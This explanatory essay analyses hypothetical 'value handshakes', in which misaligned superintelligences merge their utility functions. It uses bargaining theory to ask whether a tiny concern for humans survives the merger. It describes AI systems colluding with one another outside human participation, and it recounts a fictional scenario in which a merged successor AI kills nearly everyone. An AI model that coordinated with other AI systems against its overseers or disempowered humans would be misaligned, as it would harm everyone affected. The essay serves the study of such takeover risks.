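# What happens to an AI's small concern for humans when AI systems merge their utility functions

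## Value handshakes and the idea of a weak concern for humans

A value handshake is a hypothetical agreement between powerful AI systems that have different goals. The systems adopt one combined goal, which weights each original goal by its owner's bargaining power, instead of fighting over resources or dividing them. In many versions they build a joint successor and hand everything over to it, so the agreement is also called a merger. The idea comes from speculation about how superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human, would act if they met.

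Some researchers hope that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, might care about humans a little even if it wants mostly strange things. That might be enough for humans to survive, since keeping them alive would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. But if the AI merges its utility function with those of AIs that do not care about humans at all, its small concern for humans becomes part of the negotiation, along with everything else it wants.

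The theory describes each AI by its utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. The AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an AI's utility is the number of paperclips in existence, and it can either make a million for certain or take an even chance of three million or none. The gamble has an expected utility of 1.5 million, so the AI gambles. If its utility were instead the square root of the number of paperclips, the AI would take the sure million, which would have a utility of 1,000, while the gamble's expected utility would be only about 866. Doubling all of an AI's utilities changes none of its choices, so their scale is arbitrary, which becomes a problem when two AIs want to add their functions together.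 Today's language models contain no explicit utility function, so the description is an idealization of how a more capable and more consistent system might behave.

### Trade or merge

The merger idea goes back at least to July 2008, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, posted *trade or merge?* to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. Dai began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have higher agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running an organization pursue their own ends instead of its owners'.

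Two AIs face the same choice, and Dai thought merging would suit them much better. They can build a third AI that optimizes a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI has no private goals, so it avoids the agency costs of a merged corporation. Each original AI has to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will optimize the agreed function. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an already running AI contains, but he gave no argument for that beyond its plausibility.

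If Dai was right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent remained. AIs that cannot merge could still rewrite themselves to share one combined utility function, with a trusted third party to enforce the deal. This process might stall at the last two AIs, because no third party would be left. Dai also noted that the successor would combine its parents' prior beliefs as well as their utility functions.

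Scott Alexander, the author of the blog Slate Star Codex, named the idea in a short story from around 2012, which he reposted as *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017). In the story, a newly built superintelligence reasons that an older and stronger one almost certainly exists somewhere, and it negotiates its surrender with a simulation of that rival. The simulated rival explains that some pairs of superintelligences perform a "values handshake" and adopt the vector average of their two value systems, while other pairs leave the weaker party its own star system.

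The standard illustration comes from Alexander's later essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), which the wiki of the forum LessWrong quotes to define "value handshake". Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. If the two went to war, either might be destroyed, and both would spend resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left weak enough for a third party to destroy, and the loser might do something terrible, such as destroying the universe. If both can predict who would win, they would also learn nothing new by fighting. So if they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning, they can rewrite themselves as one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. (Weighting two goals 60-40 need not produce a 60-40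 mix of the two products.) Alexander argues that this is better than splitting the universe because the successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, with no need for trade, and can present a united front to outsiders.

One reader of the story, commenting as aphyer, objected to the case for peace because an AI whose utility is strictly proportional to paperclips would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of a whole universe of them to the certainty of half a universe. This is correct, since such an AI places no value on certainty itself, but it can still gain from merging if war wastes resources. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of all resources. The paperclip AI, with its 60 percent chance of winning, then expects 54 percent of the original total from fighting, and the thumbtack AI expects 36 percent. If they merge, they can divide the remaining tenth between them. For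 AIs of this kind, the argument for merging therefore depends almost entirely on war being destructive, and it is much weaker if one side could win quickly using few resources.

In the darker ending of the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, two misaligned superintelligences, one American and one Chinese, propose to end an arms race by replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. The two governments believe it will want both nations, and everyone else, to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs. It waits until its position is secure, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans have got in the way of its factories. The merger works as Dai and Alexander described, but it does nothing for humans because neither AI had any real concern for them.

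### The dispute over tiny amounts of kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued for years with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about whether a misaligned AI would have any concern for humans to bring to a merger. Christiano calls this concern kindness, meaning that the AI cares whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He measures it by the fraction of the AI's resources that would go to helping them. The three disagree about whether that fraction would reach even one trillionth.

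Christiano argues from humans, the only smart minds anyone has been able to observe, who spend well over a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weaker creatures. He also argues that evolved or trained minds have many messy preferences, so kindness could arise in many ways, and that there is almost no selection pressure against such a small amount of it. In a comment under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and said people would willingly spend more than that on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He could see putting the odds that an AI cares a bit as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

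Soares says in the post that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on itself, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. But in a reply to Christiano, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. He expects that AI to build an improved facsimile, much as people who set out to preserve nature might first remove the animal suffering. The last pages of *AI 2027* describe such an outcome, with bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves, sitting in offices and approving of everything they see.

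In a follow-up Q&A with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about humans only a tiny amount to spare them, but he objected that a tiny concern is no easier to build in. Somebody still has to write all of Windows 11 for a computer that runs it only a tiny part of the time. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build in a small concern deliberately, but it does not quite answer Christiano, who thinks the concern might arise without anybody building it in, as it did in humans. Yudkowsky's better-known essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues only against the belief that an AI with no concern for humans would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Its example is Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but will not hand over $77 for a purpose that is not his. Christiano can accept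 this, since his own argument also depends on the AI having some preference about humans.

The main question is what exactly an AI with a small concern for humans would care about. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that picking up some humanlike values does not give an AI the full set of human values at a low weight. An AI that preferred "free people getting what they want", for example, might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also alter this one, as people's dislike of suffering alters their wish to preserve nature.

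Christiano answered a version of this in his exchange with Soares. He said that people who try to help a creature and find that it hates the help will normally try something else, and that they can avoid killing it without a perfect theory of what it wants. That seems right about most people. It is harder to say whether it also applies to an AI, and neither side has much more than one example to reason from.

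Christiano also suggested measuring kindness by treating a mind as an economy of subagents, parts with goals of their own, and asking what fraction of them are kind, "or were kind pre-bargain". He evidently meant that the parts of a single mind might strike deals with one another, so a part could be kind before the deal and bound by its terms afterwards. Two AIs that merge do the same thing on a larger scale. Christiano also thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover, because the rivals might seize resources from humans, or wreck the planet through hasty industry, to get a few days ahead of each other. A merger would remove that danger, but it would also put the kind part of one AI into a bargain with the other AI.

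### The running example

Suppose there are two AIs, A and B. B's utility function consists entirely of its main goal. A's main goal makes up nearly all of its utility function, but the function also includes a weak pro-human term that rises when humans survive and do well. The weight of that term is ε (epsilon).

U_A = (1 − ε) · (A's main goal) + ε · (human welfare)

U_B = B's main goal

Let ε be one millionth, a level of kindness that Christiano estimates humans exceed. "Human welfare" here means something that humans would recognize as their welfare. The example assumes that A's concern is for human welfare in this sense, which Soares and Yudkowsky dispute. If they are right, A's term is about something else, and its survival through the merger would be no comfort.

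When A and B merge, A's whole function receives the weight λ (lambda) and B's receives the rest.

merged function = λU_A + (1 − λ)U_B

Multiplied out, it has three parts:

λ(1 − ε) · (A's main goal) + λε · (human welfare) + (1 − λ) · (B's main goal)

The weight on human welfare is now λε, which is why people fear dilution. If A and B are equally strong, λ is one half and the weight is half a millionth. If A is the weaker party and λ is only a tenth, the weight is a ten-millionth. If A is one of a thousand equal parties and none of the others care about humans, the weight falls to a billionth.

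The small weight on human welfare can be misleading, though, because the merger doesn't change the balance within A's part of the function. The ratio of human welfare to A's main goal is still one to 999,999. But human welfare now also competes with B's main goal, which has a million times as much weight in an equal merger. On the other hand, the merged system also controls B's former resources, none of which B alone would have used for humans, so the smaller weight applies to a larger pool of resources.

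If humans, or an AI fully aligned with them, took part in the bargain, they would have a λ of their own, set by their bargaining power, and no ε would shrink it. Even a weight of one percent would be 20,000 times the weight that human welfare gets in the equal merger of A and B. Alexander relies on something like this in his essay when he imagines a pact among superintelligences across many universes. Altruistic values enter the common function because species with altruistic values built some of the members. In *AI 2027*, the governments believe that they have secured a place for their citizens' interests, but the only parties to the deal are the two AIs. Humans are in that position for most of what follows, taking no part in the bargain and relying only on the one-millionth weight that A gives their welfare.

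Three things can happen to that millionth. It can survive, meaning the merged system spends enough on humans to keep them alive and well, however small the weight. It can lose all effect, either because the term disappears from the function or because it remains but never changes a decision, since other uses of the resources always count for more. Or A can trade it away, agreeing to a successor that does not protect humans in return for something A values more because of its main goal.

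## How the weights in a merged utility function are set

Dai and Alexander both assumed that a successor would maximize a weighted sum of its parents' utility functions. It could instead follow another rule, such as always helping whichever goal is doing worse or maximizing the product of the two utilities. Economists had a good argument for the sum decades before anyone applied it to AIs, but that argument doesn't determine the weights. The weight on A's function, λ, controls how much of A's small concern for humans carries over into the merged function.

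### Why a sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved the key theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), a paper in ethics about how a judgement of what is good overall should depend on what is good for each person. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the theorem's assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each person ranks lotteries, which are options whose results depend on chance, and both these rankings and the overall ranking satisfy expected utility theory. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Under these assumptions, the overall ranking must match a weighted sum of people's utilities.

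*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a short proof using two people and some fruit, which also works for A, B and their successor. Suppose each AI's scale is set so that 0 stands for some bad outcome, and consider two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings an outcome worth 5 to A and 3 to B, and tails brings an outcome worth 0 to both. In the second, heads brings 5 to A and 0 to B, and tails brings 0 to A and 3 to B. Both tosses give A an even chance of 5 and B an even chance of 3, so A and B are each indifferent between them, and the successor must be too. Since the successor values a lottery at its probability-weighted average, its value for the outcome (5, 3) must equal its value for (5, 0) plus its value for (0, 3). When B gets 0 whatever happens, the successor must rank lotteries exactly as A does, so its value for (5, 0) must be 5 times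 some constant. The same reasoning gives a constant for B, and these two constants are the weights.

A successor that always helped whichever goal was doing worse would fail this test. It would prefer the coin toss in which A and B do well or badly together, even if that toss gave both of them slightly worse odds.

Critics of the theorem doubt that a good society has to rank lotteries this way, since it might also care about giving people fair chances. Two AIs can avoid that dispute, because *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) reaches the same result without assuming anything about how the successor ranks outcomes. It assumes only that the parents want a Pareto optimal policy (a policy is a plan for what to do in every situation), and that the successor can choose between policies once and for all, using a random number drawn before it starts.

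Each available policy is a point on a graph with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Choosing randomly between two policies can achieve any point on the line between them, so the set of achievable points is convex. The Pareto optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. Through any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The line's slope gives a pair of weights, and the policy at that point maximizes the sum of the two utilities with those weights. Conversely, if a policy maximizes some weighted sum, no other policy is better for both AIs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) calls this the Polytope Lemma because the set is a polytope, a figure with flat sides and corners.

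If the two AIs share the same beliefs, they get a single utility function with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they don't, the weights have to shift as events confirm one side's predictions. Every point on the edge has its own weights, and the lemma gives no reason to choose one point over another. As Critch notes, maximizing one player's utility and ignoring the other's is also Pareto optimal, and no two nations would agree to it. Harsanyi argued separately for giving everyone equal weight, based on what a person would choose without knowing which member of society they were going to be. This argument has little force for two AIs that know which one they are.

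### Bargaining from the disagreement point

To pick a point on the edge, the AIs have to bargain, and each will compare any offer with what it expects if there is no deal. This is the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that two rational bargainers of equal skill would choose the outcome that maximizes

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are the utilities each gets from the deal and d_A and d_B are the utilities each gets without one. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets a few reasonable conditions. It never picks a deal if another would be better for both, it treats the bargainers alike when their positions are alike, and its answer stays the same if they rule out deals they would not have chosen anyway.

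Suppose that A and B value resources linearly and face the same war as the paperclip and thumbtack AIs. If total resources are 1, d_A is 0.54 and d_B is 0.36. The Nash solution gives 0.59 to A and 0.41 to B, so each gains 0.05 and the product is 0.0025. Giving A exactly 0.60 would lower the product to 0.0024. With linear goals, the Nash solution gives each side what it could expect from fighting plus half of the resources saved by not fighting.

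A's concern for humans hardly affects this bargain. If war would certainly kill the humans and a deal would save them, A has slightly more to lose from war than B does, so its share falls by half a millionth of all resources. A's concern therefore gives humans no bargaining power.

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that compromises between powerful agents with different values are necessarily weighted by power, even if people find this unfair. The weights depend on each side's probability of winning if the fight went on, which should be roughly proportional to its resources and potential for growth. Tomasik credits the political scientist James Fearon with the same point about states. If two states both know the odds of victory, they should prefer a settlement near those odds to a war. A side that expects to grow should be careful about settling early,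 just as startup founders might turn down an offer because they expect a better one.

Setting λ equal to A's chance of winning, which Tomasik does not propose, would fail in one of his essay's examples. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, suffering included, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering even if that means losing habitats. Each side's utility runs from 0 for total defeat to 100 for total victory. The ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 percent, so without a deal their expected utilities are 80 and 20. Their goals are partly compatible, since the welfarists could start with the animals the ecologists care about least. Tomasik models the possible deals as a curve, where the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 if the welfarists get w.

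On this curve, the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89. A successor that maximized a weighted sum would choose this deal if it gave the welfarists a weight of 0.4, twice their chance of winning. If it gave them a weight of 0.2, equal to their chance of winning, they would get only 12.5. They would refuse that deal because they would get 20 by fighting.

At the Nash solution, each side's weight is inversely proportional to its gain over the disagreement point, so the side that gains less gets the larger weight. In this case the ecologists gain about 9 and the welfarists about 13. If the welfarists had only a 1 percent chance of winning, their weight would still be about 0.11. The curve is only an illustration, but it suggests that a weak party's weight can be much larger than its power when the two goals are partly compatible. That would help humans if the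 weaker of two AIs had a small concern for them.

Power is also not the only thing that counts. In another of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximizer has twice the power of a staple maximizer, but there is a staple design with room for paperclips inside. The staple maximizer can offer to use it in return for more than a third of the resources, and both would do better. (A party can also threaten damage to make the other's disagreement point worse, which raises problems of its own.)

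### Disagreement about the rule

Two AIs that accept all of this can still disagree about where on the edge to settle, because nobody has found a rule that everyone accepts as fair. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a well-known rival to Nash's, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. A third rule gives both sides equal gains. On Tomasik's curve, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the welfarists 33.5 and the ecologists 88.8, while the equal-gains rule gives them 30.6 and 90.6. The ecologists therefore have a reason to argue for equal gains and the welfarists for Kalai–Smorodinsky. Either could insist on its preferred deal, because if one side holds firm on a division that leaves both better off than fighting, the other can't do better than accept it.

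There is even less agreement on how to divide the benefits among more than two parties. Tomasik points to three rival methods, which may each give a different answer. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), the economist Eric Rasmusen notes that Nash's conditions extend to any number of players, but that no model of how more than two of them would actually bargain has become standard.

The choice of rule affects whether the AIs can avoid war, but it probably matters less for the weak pro-human term. On Tomasik's curve, the three rules give the welfarists a weight between 0.38 and 0.40. If A were in their position, the weight on human welfare would be about 0.4 millionths under any of the three rules.

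### No common scale

The choice of scale can matter much more. If A and B agree on equal weights, doubling all of A's utilities has the same effect as raising λ to two thirds, although A's preferences haven't changed. No scale is the correct one because, as Greaves points out, ranking lotteries separately for each person provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's.

One of Nash's examples shows the same problem in a bargain. Bill and Jack have nine items between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's scales, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If a single agent owned all nine items and gave each to whoever had the higher weighted utility for it, with the two weights summing to one, it would divide them the same way if Bill's weight were between a quarter and a third. If all of Bill's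 utilities were doubled, his weight would have to be between a seventh and a fifth to give the same division.

The Nash solution does not depend on how the utility functions are scaled. Doubling one side's gains doubles the product of gains for every deal, so the same deal still has the highest product. The AIs could therefore bargain over outcomes first, then work out which weights produce the chosen deal on whatever scales they like. But AIs that bargained directly over λ, as in most informal accounts of value handshakes, would have to agree on a scale first.

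A common choice is range normalization, which sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Tomasik's scale from 0 to 100 and the scale Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use for fruit are both of this kind. Variance normalization rescales each agent's utilities so that their variance over some set of possible outcomes is 1. The same λ can mean very different things under the two methods, even though both sound neutral.

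Both methods rescale A's function as a whole, so they change the weight of human welfare relative to B's main goal but not relative to A's. The ratio of one to a million in an equal merger is based on both functions running from 0 to 1.

Suppose B values having no resources at 0, having all of them at 1, and some terrible outcome, such as a successor devoted to the opposite of its goal, at −9. If the range includes that outcome, everything between no resources and all of them falls within the top tenth of B's scale. B's main goal then counts for a tenth as much in ordinary decisions about resources, so human welfare counts for ten times as much relative to it. If the AIs decide that the terrible outcome will never happen and leave it out of the range, human welfare loses this advantage.

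Variance normalization can have the opposite effect. Suppose there are ten thousand outcomes, and A's utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. B's main goal is achieved in only one outcome, so B's utility is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Range normalization changes neither function. Variance normalization multiplies A's function by about 3.5 and B's by 100, because B's utilities hardly vary. The weight of human welfare relative to B's main goal falls from one millionth to about one 29-millionth, although λ is still one half.

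This effect has no obvious limit, since an agent could dread an outcome a million times as bad as its best outcome is good. The AIs would also have to bargain over which outcomes to count.

### Weight and share

Weights of 60-40, like those of Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs, need not divide the resources 60-40. To see why, leave the pro-human term aside and suppose that A's and B's main goals are linear and compete for the same resources. If the successor spends a fraction x on A's goal and the rest on B's, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its utility is

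0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

The merged utility is highest when x is 1, so A's goal gets everything. This is because every unit of resources, from the first to the last, adds 0.6 if the successor spends it on A's goal and 0.4 if it spends it on B's. If λ is below one half, B's goal gets everything. At exactly one half, the successor is indifferent between all splits, so no value of λ makes it prefer a 60-40 split.

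Tomasik makes a similar slip when adding up values as vectors. If the paperclip maximizer has twice the power of the staple maximizer, the sum is two parts paperclips to one part staples, and Tomasik takes this to mean that two thirds of the resources go to paperclips. That split is a sensible target for a compromise, but a successor that maximized twice the number of paperclips plus the number of staples would make no staples if both took the same resources to make.

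Curved utilities bring weight and share closer together. If both AIs value resources logarithmically, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a 60-40 split. If both value the square root of their resources, A's goal gets about 69 percent. But weight and share can move in opposite directions. Rasmusen finds that a more risk-averse bargainer gets a smaller share, and the Nash solution gives the same result. Suppose A values the square root of its resources, B values resources linearly, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution then gives A only a third of the resources, but the successor must put a weight λ of about 0.54 on A's goal to produce that split.

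Two AIs with linear goals need something besides weights to specify the deal they want. In the war example, every split of the resources lies on one straight line, because whatever A gives up, B gains. Critch calls a flat stretch like this a facet of the Pareto boundary. The weights only determine which facet the successor is on, and here equal weights allow any point on it, including one where B gets nothing. B would prefer war to a share below 0.36, and A would prefer war to a share below 0.54, so only splits that give A between 0.54 and 0.64 are acceptable to both.

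The AIs could divide the resources explicitly, giving 59 percent to a system that maximizes A's function and 41 percent to one that maximizes B's. Human welfare would then compete only with A's main goal, but only for A's share of the resources. The AIs would also lose the main advantage Alexander saw in merging, that a single successor can use each resource for whichever goal it suits best.

The two AIs could also hold a lottery. Nash suggested that a fair bargain might be a random draw to decide who gains. An AI with a linear goal is indifferent between 59 percent of the resources and a 59 percent chance of all of them. Humans are not indifferent, because if the winner's utility function simply replaces the loser's, they get A's full concern with a probability of 59 percent and nothing with a probability of 41 percent. A could probably do better by giving B a little in return for keeping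 the humans alive whichever side wins. If B would accept less for this than A would be willing to give, the simple lottery is not Pareto optimal.

Critch suggests slightly changing both AIs' utility functions so that the flat stretch curves a little and the successor has a single best point on it. In the war example, the AIs could subtract 0.00041 times the square of A's share from A's utility and 0.00059 times the square of B's share from B's. With equal weights, the successor would then choose 59 percent for A and 41 percent for B.

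The adjustment lowers A's utility by about 0.00014, which is negligible compared with A's main goal but more than a hundred times the most that human welfare could add to it. This does no harm if the AIs leave the rest of A's function intact. But if they also simplify the merged function by dropping terms smaller than such corrections, the pro-human term would be among the first they drop.

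## When a small weight is still enough to protect humans

Suppose the AIs don't simplify the merged function, so human welfare keeps its full weight of λε, which is half a millionth when A and B are equally strong. Whether this is enough to protect humans depends on how many resources it takes to keep them alive, and on how the value of a goal grows as the successor devotes more to it. A linear goal gains the same value from every unit of resources. A saturating goal gains value up to some limit and then stops. A logarithmic goal never stops gaining value, but each unit adds less than the one before.

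### What humans cost

The simplest measure of the cost is sunlight. A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, and Earth would go dark unless the shell had a gap in it. Earth's radius r is about 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. The planet catches the light that falls on a disc of area πr², while at that distance all the Sun's light covers a sphere of area 4πd². The fraction that reaches Earth is therefore

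c = πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 2.2 billion. The $77 that Yudkowsky compares with Arnault's $170 billion in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* is the same fraction.

Humans could live on much less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive. That is about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth, not counting the energy lost in growing food. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that it might take a trillionth of all resources to keep humans only as uploads, digital copies of their minds that run on computers. Many people would not count that as survival. Besides using light, sparing Earth could delay the AIs' industrial growth, but the calculations below use c and, unless noted, treat the Sun's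 output as all the resources there are.

### If A wants as many happy humans as possible

Suppose A's pro-human term is linear, so that each additional happy human adds the same small amount. If A had no rival, each unit of resources would add 0.999999 to its utility when spent on its main goal and 0.000001 when spent on humans. A would therefore spend nothing on humans.

A prefers a world with more happy people in it, as long as nothing else changes, though this may seem an odd thing to call concern for humans. As a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay points out, an AI might prefer a world with one more happy human to the same world without that person, and still turn all available matter into something it likes better.

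In the merged function, A's main goal still has 999,999 times the weight of human welfare, so humans still get nothing. The merger doesn't make them worse off, because A would never have helped them.

The merger does leave humans worse off if A's main goal is the one that saturates. Suppose A wants one computer the size of Jupiter and has no use for a second. Without a rival, A would have a great deal left over, and even a linear concern for humans with a weight of one millionth would make it spend the rest on them. If B's goal is linear, the successor will spend the rest on B's goal instead, unless λε is larger than 1 − λ, which requires A's weight, λ, to be more than 99.9999 percent.

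Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that A would be like this. If training gives an AI a hundred different wants, a little more energy will probably always help satisfy at least one of them. This is also a good reason to treat the main goals as linear, because even if parts of them saturate, the AI will spend most of its resources on the parts that don't.

### If A wants the existing humans to be safe

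Now suppose that A wants the people who already exist to survive and live well, and that Earth's sunlight is enough for this. A's pro-human term rises steadily until the resources used for this reach c, then stays flat. Both main goals are linear.

The first c of resources that the successor spends on humans adds λε in total, or λε/c per unit. A unit spent on A's main goal adds λ(1 − ε), and a unit spent on B's adds 1 − λ. The successor will therefore provide for humans if

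λε / c > the larger of λ(1 − ε) and 1 − λ

The weight on humans (ε) is one millionth, and satisfying that concern takes a 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ share of the successor's resources (c). The weight is therefore about 2,200 times the share needed, which is why a small concern can have a large effect here. Someone with Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion who gave a cause the same weight would pay up to $170,000 for it, and the cause would cost $77.

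If λ is one half, a unit spent on humans adds about 1,100 and a unit spent on either main goal adds about a half, so humans are safe by a factor of about 2,200. If λ is 0.01, a unit spent on humans adds 22 and a unit spent on B's main goal adds 0.99, so they are still safe. If λ is 0.0001, a unit spent on humans adds only 0.22, against 0.9999 for B's main goal, and they get nothing. The break-even point is a λ of about one in 2,200. Because the pro-human term is linear up to c, the successor stops providing for humans entirely just below the break-even point, rather than providing less.

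This makes the fear of dilution look exaggerated. In the earlier case of a thousand equal parties, the weight on human welfare is only a billionth. But suppose the thousand main goals are all different and compete for the same resources. A unit spent on humans adds 2.2, and it only has to add more than a unit spent on the heaviest of those goals, which adds about 0.001. The margin is still about 2,200 to 1. Even if the other 999 parties all want the same thing, their combined weight is 0.999, which is less than 2.2.

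The smallest λ at which the successor would protect humans depends on ε and on the cost. The table gives its values.

| Weight of human welfare in A's function (ε) | Cost: Earth's sunlight | Cost: a trillionth of resources |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in a million |
| One billionth | 0.31 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One trillionth | No λ is enough | 0.5 |

Christiano and Soares argue about kindness at the level of one trillionth. An AI that cared that little would not leave Earth its sunlight, even with no rival. It might care just enough to keep humans as uploads, if Greenblatt's guess about the resources uploads need is right.

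A commenter under Greenblatt's post worries that an AI might care about countless other things as much as it cares about humans, and that together they would crowd humans out. This is less of a problem if each concern takes few resources to satisfy. A's function can have at most a million terms with a weight of one millionth. If each required as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, all of them together would use 0.045 percent of the Sun's output, so the successor could satisfy them all. They would crowd humans out only if satisfying them required the same particular thing that humans need, such as Earth itself.

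### When A keeps its own share

With these fixed weights and a λ of 0.01, the successor leaves Earth its sunlight and spends everything else on B's main goal, with nothing for A's. A would be unlikely to agree to this if it expected to win a war one time in a hundred. Like the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, two AIs with linear main goals would probably agree to divide the resources, and the successor would then spend A's share according to A's function.

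In that case, spending c on humans gains A ε and costs its main goal c(1 − ε). The condition is

ε > c(1 − ε)

which is the same condition A would face if it had no rival. A's bargaining power has dropped out. An A with only one ten-thousandth of all resources would still protect humans, at a cost of about 4.5 millionths of its share, although a λ of one ten-thousandth in a fixed-weight merger would leave them with nothing. The only further condition is that A's share must be larger than c. If it were smaller, A would spend all of it on humans and it still would not be enough.

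A's share would also have to include the light that falls on Earth. B should be willing to agree to this, since other sunlight would serve its purposes equally well. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI could change the long-term future, lists this kind of difference as one reason groups with different values would still trade in a technologically mature society. For example, one group might value resources in our solar system more than those in distant galaxies, while another has no preference.

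Economists call a function like A's quasilinear because it is linear in one good and has diminishing returns in another. Forethought points out that timing matters for people with such preferences. If they bargain while they are poor, they can get most of what they want from the goods with diminishing returns, but once they are rich, they want ever more of the linear good. Timing matters much less for A's pro-human term, because satisfying it takes so few resources that A could do so while still very poor by the standards of a superintelligence.

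### A share of wealth or a fixed price

The analysis so far has included only the Sun's output, but superintelligences could presumably reach much more. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a LessWrong essay, puts the reachable universe at about four billion galaxies. It matters a great deal whether A's concern for humans grows with its wealth.

One commenter argued that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly with spending a small percentage of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 chooses peaches every time, not apples one percent of the time. If preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy, that may be less than a billionth of the total, but the galaxy still contains about a hundred billion stars, which an AI with linear goals would want to use.

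Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however rich one turned out to be. He agreed that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare humans, but said people often care in other ways too. He thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought it very implausible that a superintelligence would be insensitive to scale in this way, since a general insensitivity to scale would damage many of its abilities.

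The commenter with the peaches is right about A as the running example defines it. A's function fixes an exchange rate between human welfare and its main goal, and discovering more galaxies gives A no reason to change that rate. If ε compares human welfare with a main goal that has the Sun's entire output, A will give up at most a millionth of one Sun's output to keep humans safe, even when it owns a billion Suns. That is still 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but it is far less than a galaxy's output, so A would not protect humans if doing so required giving up a galaxy.

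If ε instead compares human welfare with A's main goal getting the entire reachable universe, a millionth is worth about 4,000 galaxies, and A would protect humans almost no matter what it had to give up. The same ε can therefore describe an AI that would give up 4,000 galaxies for humans or one that would not give up a single star. An estimate of an AI's kindness means little without an estimate of how much the AI thinks it could own.

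Large absolute numbers cause similar confusion. Another commenter calculated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable, about 100 times their body weight, could perform around 10³⁹ computations every second, roughly what all existing computers could do in three billion years. The commenter concluded that no misaligned AI would keep biological humans. But at 100 times body weight each, eight billion people would need only about one part in 40 trillion of the mass of the planets. The 10³⁹ figure measures how much any matter is worth to an advanced AI, but not how much of that value the AI would give up for humans.

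### If the value never stops growing

Suppose now that all three parts of the merged function are logarithmic. Let a, b and h be the fractions of resources that go to A's main goal, B's main goal and humans. The successor maximizes

λ(1 − ε) ln a + (1 − λ) ln b + λε ln h

where a, b and h add up to 1. An additional unit spent on a logarithmic goal adds the goal's weight divided by the share it already has. If this number is higher for one goal than for another, the successor gains by moving resources to the first, so it will keep moving them until the numbers are equal. They are equal when each goal's share matches its weight. Humans get exactly λε of everything.

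If λ is 0.1, humans get 10⁻⁷ of the Sun's output, about 220 times the light that reaches Earth. If λ is one half, they get about 1,100 times that light. If λ is 0.0001, they get a fifth of Earth's present sunlight. The oceans would freeze, but that much light could still power shelters for everyone.

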